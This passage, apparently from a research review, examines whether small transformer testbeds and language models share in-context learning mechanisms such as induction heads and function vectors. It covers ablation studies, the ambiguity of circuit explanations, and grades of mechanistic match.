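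A further experiment suggests why the attention pattern survived. The researchers took the output of an early layer in a partly trained model, which contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest induction score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Random starting weights apparently incline some heads toward this pattern, and previous-token information is useful for other purposes, such as joining pieces of words. A weak induction pattern could therefore appear without training pressure to copy.

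Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them reduced abstractive accuracy more than removing the heads with high induction scores. These results count against the explanation, considered by Yin and Steinhardt, that function vectors develop from an early induction stage, at least if that stage must be strong and sudden. They don't rule out a weaker version, because the HAPAX model kept one strong induction head and some ability to copy.

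The two models also depended differently on previous-token heads. Removing the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as more of these heads were removed. So the models didn't work in quite the same way, although they had nearly the same average accuracy and both used function-vector heads. They shared an architecture, training text and initial weights, and differed only in which positions counted toward the loss. A testbed and a language model differ in far more than that, so similar few-shot accuracy is even weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

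### Training with extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts artificial snippets into natural text during pretraining. In the first version, each snippet has 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third chooses between forward and reverse order at random each time.

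The snippets are most common at the start of training. Before each natural sequence, the program inserts one with probability

*m*(*t*) = 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *t* is the number of natural tokens seen so far and *T* is the planned total. The probability falls from one half to about zero, with an average of about one quarter. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, every model had the same number of training steps and used the same amount of computation.

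At the two smaller sizes, adding copying snippets moved induction heads to earlier layers, by about three layers at 0.13 billion parameters and two at 0.5 billion. At 1 billion, the pattern reversed, and the natural-text model had induction heads in the earliest layers and the highest scores there. Snippets with reversed copies never produced heads that copied backward. Sabry and Belz write that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity", but their results at 1 billion parameters don't support this.

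Few-shot performance didn't consistently improve at any size. On 14 standard benchmarks the four kinds of model were nearly equal, but this isn't very informative, because many of the scores were close to guessing. The largest models scored about 27% on MMLU, for example, where guessing gives 25%. A set of 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the first item in a list, separated the models better:

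| Training data | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With forward copies | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed copies | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model was clearly best, even at tasks that seem to call for copying. When asked for the first of three listed items, it scored 69.4%, versus 46.0% to 54.1% for the models trained on copying. Repeating a random sequence is evidently a different skill from selecting the right item to repeat, and training on random sequences didn't improve selection.

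#### Removing the induction heads

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured accuracy on the 19 tasks again. These are the results at 1 billion parameters, with changes relative to each model's intact accuracy:

| Training data | Intact | Without induction heads | Change | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 20.0% | 16.1% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
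| With forward copies | 15.2% | 13.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | 14.7% | 12.8% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 14.9% | 13.6% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The natural-text model lost the most at the smaller sizes too. Sabry and Belz conclude that its performance depended more on its induction heads, which they describe as more "load-bearing". They suggest that extra training on copying creates several redundant heads, so removing a few does less damage.

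The evidence for redundancy is limited. Sabry and Belz describe their ablation as removing the top 2% of heads, but they always removed at least one head per layer, which comes to 4% to 8% of all heads in these models. Many of these heads weren't induction heads. At 1 billion parameters, they removed 30 heads from each model, and by their count only 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and six in the model trained with forward copies. The ablation may have hurt the natural-text model more simply because it removed twice as many induction heads. They also didn't spare function-vector heads, a step Yin and Steinhardt had found necessary for separating the two kinds of head.

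The differences are also small in absolute terms. After subtracting the effect of random ablation, the natural-text model lost 15.5% and the model with reversed copies lost 13.6%. Comparisons at 0.13 billion parameters are mostly noise. Removing random heads at that model size appeared to improve the natural-text model by 17%, but this was a gain of less than one percentage point because its intact accuracy was only 5.3%.

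The snippets also displaced natural text, because the total amount of training was fixed. If each 41-token snippet used up a whole 1,024-token slot, they displaced at least a fifth of the natural text. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 21.8 to about 26 at the smallest model size and from 14.1 to 14.9 at the largest. Less natural text could explain some of the lower few-shot scores without any change in how the models use induction heads. Even without its highest-scoring heads, the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model outperformed the other three models with all their heads intact, so its advantage can't come only from those heads. A control that replaced the same amount of text with snippets containing no repetition would separate the effect of copying practice from that of lost text.

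#### Installing the circuit directly

Adding a copying circuit to a model without replacing any of its later training text can help for a while. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter models on one set of text, reset everything tied to the vocabulary, and then trained them on English. After 30 million words, a model that started this way had a perplexity of 70.9, versus 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

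Most of this benefit came from an induction circuit. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model recovered 79% of the benefit, compared with 37% for the first layer with six random heads. A hand-built circuit that used a few measurements from the trained model, but none of its weights, recovered all of it. Resetting the first layer and the six heads in the trained model left only 6% of the benefit. Resetting the six heads alone left 59%, so much of the loss was due to the first layer, which the circuit relies on.

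The advantage shrank as the random model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words, and was about 4% by 100 million. The experiment shows that an induction circuit can improve prediction early in training, but Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, not few-shot accuracy. The result also suggests that the n-gram heads Akyürek and colleagues built into language models might help less with longer training.

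### Presence and necessity

A mechanism is present in a model if researchers can find its parts, for example by measuring attention. It is causally necessary for a behavior if the behavior deteriorates without it. Researchers can test necessity in a finished model by ablating the mechanism, or during learning by preventing it from forming. The results of these three tests can differ. In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, induction heads were present, but ablating them had little effect on few-shot tasks when the function-vector heads were left intact.

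Even for copying, a high induction score is a poor guide to how much a model depends on any one head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, each with at least one head scoring 0.87 or higher. Disabling the highest-scoring head significantly reduced in-context copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had a weak or nonsignificant effect in the GPT-2 models. Other heads may have taken over in the GPT-2 models, so the result doesn't show that they copy without induction heads. Still, finding induction heads in both a testbed and a language model shows only that the two share a component.

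### From copying to applying rules

Suppressing copying also doesn't necessarily make a model use the prompt better. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts where copying the nearest example and applying the stated rules give different answers. One prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The model is given "zud-or-um" for one big "zud" and has to produce the word for many big "wugs". The rules give "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules.

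In Pythia-2.8B, a model that preferred copying, the researchers swapped the outputs of the 16 heads with the highest induction scores for outputs from other prompts. When they supplied the correct word up to its last ending, the model chose the right ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. When it had to write the whole word, its accuracy rose only from 5% to 11%. Its accuracy on combinations that the prompt had already shown fell from 81% to 56%. The heads had been biasing the model toward the wrong answer, but it still couldn't reliably construct the right one without their influence.

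The researchers replaced 3% of the text in a further stage of training with documents that defined made-up endings and then asked questions about them. SmolLM2-1.7B went from almost never writing the correct form to nearly always doing so, and its loss on general text barely changed. Natural passages that contained definitions had no such effect. However, when the researchers trained five larger models on similar documents, the improvement didn't extend to other tests of combining rules. As with Bi-Induct, the artificial data didn't produce a general few-shot ability.

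They also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining, blocking its attention to different parts of the prompt to see which ones influenced the answer. Early on, the ending in the nearest example had the most influence. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word naming the requested number ("many" in the example) became more influential. The model's accuracy at choosing among four possible forms was below chance at both points and didn't rise above it until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had begun to use the prompt differently. The order of these two changes was less clear in some other models and in a version of the task with codes instead of word endings, and under direct fine-tuning they happened almost together.

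## Whether a mechanistic match can itself be established

Blocking attention in OLMo-2-7B revealed a change that didn't show up in its accuracy. But looking inside a network may not settle how it works, because one network can pass the usual tests for several different mechanisms. If researchers can't single out one mechanism in a testbed, they can't be sure what to look for in a language model.

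### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that every possible circuit could be listed. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

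They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. For each gate, they looked for a group of neurons that could play its role. They tested each assignment of neurons to gates with interchange interventions, a form of patching that copies a group's activations from a run on another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 assignments with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

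A made-up network with two hidden neurons shows how such ambiguity arises. Let the inputs be *a* and *b*, and let

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*, *h*₂ = max(0, 2*a* + 2*b* − 1), output = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR is the same as "OR but not AND". We can read *h*₁ as OR if any positive value counts as true, or as AND if only its highest value does. The same goes for *h*₂. So both "*h*₁ is OR and *h*₂ is AND" and "*h*₁ is AND and *h*₂ is OR" fit every row.

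An interchange intervention separates the two readings. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0, but copy *h*₁ from a run where one input is 1. The output is now 3, which counts as a 1 with a cutoff of one half. We would expect this if *h*₁ is OR, because OR has become true while AND is still false. If *h*₁ were AND, the copied value would still mean "false" and the output should stay at 0.

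Redundancy is harder to deal with, because finding a part that can do the job doesn't show that the network relies on that part alone. Suppose a network also has a separate set of neurons that computes XOR as "*a* but not *b*, or *b* but not *a*", and that it answers 1 if either set does. Each set is a perfect circuit by itself, and the two use different algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses parallel pathways of this kind and shows that adding interventions on single components restores a unique explanation. Disabling either set alone would leave the network's answers unchanged, so an explanation that mentioned only one set would be wrong.

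In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models might be less ambiguous because they have far more tasks to fit into their weights, but they are also far larger. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

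Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also consider the pragmatic reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts and controls the network's behavior. That may be enough for someone who cares only about that network, but we use a testbed to learn about a different model. Two explanations could predict the testbed's behavior equally well and still have different implications for the language model.

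The search for an explanation can also be too permissive. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed non-linear mappings between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, networks with random weights scored over 80% on interchange interventions. An algorithm for a name-completion task also matched the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. A sufficiently flexible mapping can evidently do much of the computation itself, so a claimed match needs a restricted mapping and an untrained network as a baseline.

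### Different circuits, one computation

Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted as incompatible place the same algorithm in different neurons, so they might be different samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt listed random words, then repeated the first five, and the model had to supply the sixth. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training text.

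The search for each circuit removed connections between components one at a time whenever the removal barely changed the output. Running it three times for each of five sets of words in each model gave 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared only about 37% of their combined connections. Repeated searches at the same frequency shared only about 39%, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from any difference in how the model handles rare and common words.

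The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one set of words improved accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on that set. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Previous-token and induction heads were concentrated in the part of the circuits common to all five sets.

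To check that their method could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other recalling a memorized table. In six models where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This control is especially relevant to testbeds because the main question about them is often whether a model copies or recalls.

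The study's interchange test is weaker evidence because it replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the final position and worked best in late layers, where that vector may already contain the answer. Two quite different computations could pass it. The study also compared circuits only within the same model and didn't extract circuits for few-shot prompts. It is good evidence that circuits with different connections can share a mechanism, but it can't show that two separately trained models work alike.

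### What separately trained models have in common

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for structure that survives retraining. The method finds directions in a layer's activations that both vary across inputs and affect the output. If *H* holds the activations and *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each direction, the method decomposes

*H* *J*ᵀ = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

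and uses the columns of *U* with the largest values in Σ to select a small subspace of the activations, called a core. A core is sufficient if the model still works when only the core remains, and necessary if accuracy falls to near chance without it.

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on the same four-state Markov chain from different random starting weights. Each had a necessary and sufficient core that occupied three of 64 dimensions. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after a change of coordinates. A linear rule fitted to how each core changed from one token to the next had the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain.

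This agreement is less informative than it looks, because any network that tracks the current state would produce it, however the network makes its predictions. For example, consider a chain with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and a network that represents A as +*c* and B as −*c* along some direction. From A, the average next position is 0.9*c* − 0.1*c* = 0.8*c*, and from B it is −0.8*c*. The fitted rule is therefore "multiply by 0.8" for any direction and any *c*, and 0.8 is the chain's eigenvalue. The chain also never changed, so the models didn't have to learn anything in context.

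The results on language models are more impressive. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the model used a singular or plural verb. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along each model's direction were correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

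These models evidently share a variable for grammatical number just before the answer, but that doesn't show that they identified the subject in the same way. A model that computes whether the subject is plural has to represent the result somewhere before it produces a verb.

Schiffman comes closer to comparing steps on indirect-object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The cores were at two positions, the repeated name and the final token, and a linear map described how the final core depended on the earlier one. When Schiffman swapped the earlier core, a map taken from a different language model predicted on average 60% of the resulting change in the final core. The model's own map explained 77%, and a map transferred with shuffled alignments explained none. This supports a shared link between the two stages of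 the computation, though each stage may still work differently across models.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. The method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other.

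If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *s* counts how often a network was closer to its own variant in *n* rounds of two comparisons. With 100 rounds, 110 such results out of 200 give a congruity of 0.9, and 190 give 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high for pairs with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so it also reflected broad similarities between procedures.

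On indirect-object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies that traced different circuits in them. But the families also differ in training text and architecture, which could lower the score even if both used the same algorithm. Schiffman found common structure on this task between GPT-2 and three other families, though Pythia wasn't among them. Schiffman compared a few selected directions, while congruity compares the representations more broadly, so the two results may be compatible. Whether two models count as matching depends partly on how much detail has to agree.

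The method still needs a circuit for each network, because the researchers must know which components they can safely alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier work. If a circuit leaves out a redundant route, some variants may not preserve the algorithm.

Comparing a testbed with a language model would also require both networks to process corresponding inputs. Park and colleagues' test of Llama showed that this is possible with Markov chains. Before trusting a score between two such different systems, it would be sensible to check that two testbed models get a low score when each uses a different one of the two known Markov circuits.

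### Three grades of mechanistic match

None of these methods gives a simple yes or no, but some kinds of agreement are much stronger evidence than others. The table orders them from weakest to strongest, though researchers haven't adopted this ordering as a standard.

| Grade | Induction heads | Function vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: both systems contain the component | Some heads in each attend to what followed the current token earlier and raise its probability | In each, a vector taken from demonstrations makes the model perform the task without them |
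| Dependence: the behavior needs the component in both | Disabling these heads damages the same behavior in both, and disabling other heads doesn't | Disabling the heads that supply the vector damages few-shot answers in both, and disabling other heads doesn't |
| Matched response: both react alike to the same intervention | Hiding an earlier match shifts both predictions by a similar amount | Inserting another task's vector makes both apply that task to the current query, and the effect weakens under the same conditions |

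Finding induction heads in both the testbed and the language model is weak evidence that the two work the same way, because these heads form in most transformers with at least two layers. Also, some heads in the HAPAX model had the attention pattern of an induction head but didn't copy.

Showing that a model contains a function vector already requires an intervention, but a vector that can steer a model isn't necessarily one the model normally uses. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* counts a vector as fully formed only if it works nearly as well as the demonstrations. The three-layer regression model in that study only partly met this standard. Its states for different functions had begun to separate by the last layer but still overlapped considerably.

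#### Testing for dependence

A claim of dependence has to specify the behavior involved. Language models seem to depend on induction heads more for artificial sequences than for few-shot tasks, so the same testbed could match a language model at this grade on one kind of prompt but not on another.

A model can rely on a component yet still perform well without it if a backup route takes over. In Schiffman's experiments on indirect-object identification, removing the core at the final token left the behavior largely intact, and performance fell toward chance only when Schiffman removed larger cores at both positions. Finding little effect from disabling a single component is therefore only weak evidence against a match.

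There is also ordinary sampling error. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied claims such as "two heads are enough to carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts". In GPT-2 models, estimates from 100 prompts supported such claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point. He and colleagues prove that a test which is sure to confirm a true claim, with a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

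log(1/α) / *D*

interventions. *D* is the information each intervention provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300. If the permitted experiments can't distinguish the two mechanisms at all, *D* is zero and no amount of data will help. This is the same problem as a behavioral signature with a likelihood ratio of 1.

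Many claims about heads are feasible to test in practice. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough. Ruling out every smaller set often took much more computation, because each of those sets needed its own evidence.

#### Testing for a matched response

A matched response is the hardest grade to reach by accident, because the intervention can target a point where the candidate mechanisms disagree. In the sequence ABABAABABA, five symbols follow an A. Suppose a researcher blocks the second attention layer of a Markov-chain transformer from attending to those five positions. A statistical induction head then has no symbols to average. A task-recognition circuit can still use the four pairs that start with B. All four are switches, so the circuit can identify the chain that usually switches and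 give B a probability of about 0.9.

Researchers could try the same thing in a language model, but they would have to block the information in several layers because other heads might pass it along. If both systems could then no longer predict B, that would be much stronger evidence of an induction mechanism in both than similar attention scores would be.

Researchers could test function vectors by inserting a vector from another task and varying the number of demonstrations used to produce it. In the small regression models, task vectors were clearest around the point where the error stopped falling, and they tended to become less distinct with further demonstrations. If vectors in a language model also became clearer and then less distinct, that would be a more specific match than finding vectors in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues' test of mixed tasks in Llama came close to this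 kind of evidence, although the failures they found may have a simpler explanation.

A more direct approach is to copy activity from one network into the other. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information relevant to a behavior into shared coordinates. The method then replaces those coordinates in one network with the other's and checks whether the receiving network's behavior matches the inserted information. For example, if one network has counted three items and the other five, inserting the first network's count into the second should make the second produce three responses.

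The exchange has to work in both directions. Grant points out that a one-way mapping can succeed by using activity that doesn't affect the first network's own behavior. It may also produce only a few states that work in the second network, without capturing how that network normally represents the information.

Grant tested the method mainly on small networks trained on number tasks and found that recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on the task. Applying it to a testbed and a language model would require a variable that means the same thing in both, such as which of several Markov chains produced the sequence. A successful exchange would show that the networks represent this variable in compatible ways, but they might still compute it differently.

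### Algorithms and head positions

Comparing the positions of attention heads is a poor way to decide whether two models match. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so their order within the layer makes no difference. A two-layer testbed also can't have its heads at the same depths as a 32-layer model.

Even models with the same architecture and training text can use different numbers of attention heads for the same task. In a study by He and colleagues, ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters differed only in their random seeds, and all were 91% to 99% accurate at indirect-object identification. One head was enough to carry the answer in two of the models, two heads were enough in four models, and three were enough in another three. The smallest set found in the tenth model had five heads. In one model, the number changed repeatedly during training while accuracy stayed between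 94% and 100%. If a match required the same number of heads, this model would not match its own earlier version from a few thousand training steps before.

It is more useful to compare algorithms, meaning what information each step uses, what it produces and how later steps use that output. The algorithm determines how a model will respond to a new prompt or intervention. Its description has to be specific enough to exclude alternatives. "Uses the demonstrations to infer the task" is too broad because it describes nearly every proposed mechanism, whereas "averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current token" makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

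Position still matters when it limits what a model can compute. An ordinary induction circuit needs a previous-token step before the matching step, so their order is part of the algorithm. The exact connections also matter for testing whether a proposed circuit is complete. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the connections common to all five sets of words gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy to between 0.51 and 0.99. A list of heads can therefore look like a complete explanation while leaving out connections the model needs.
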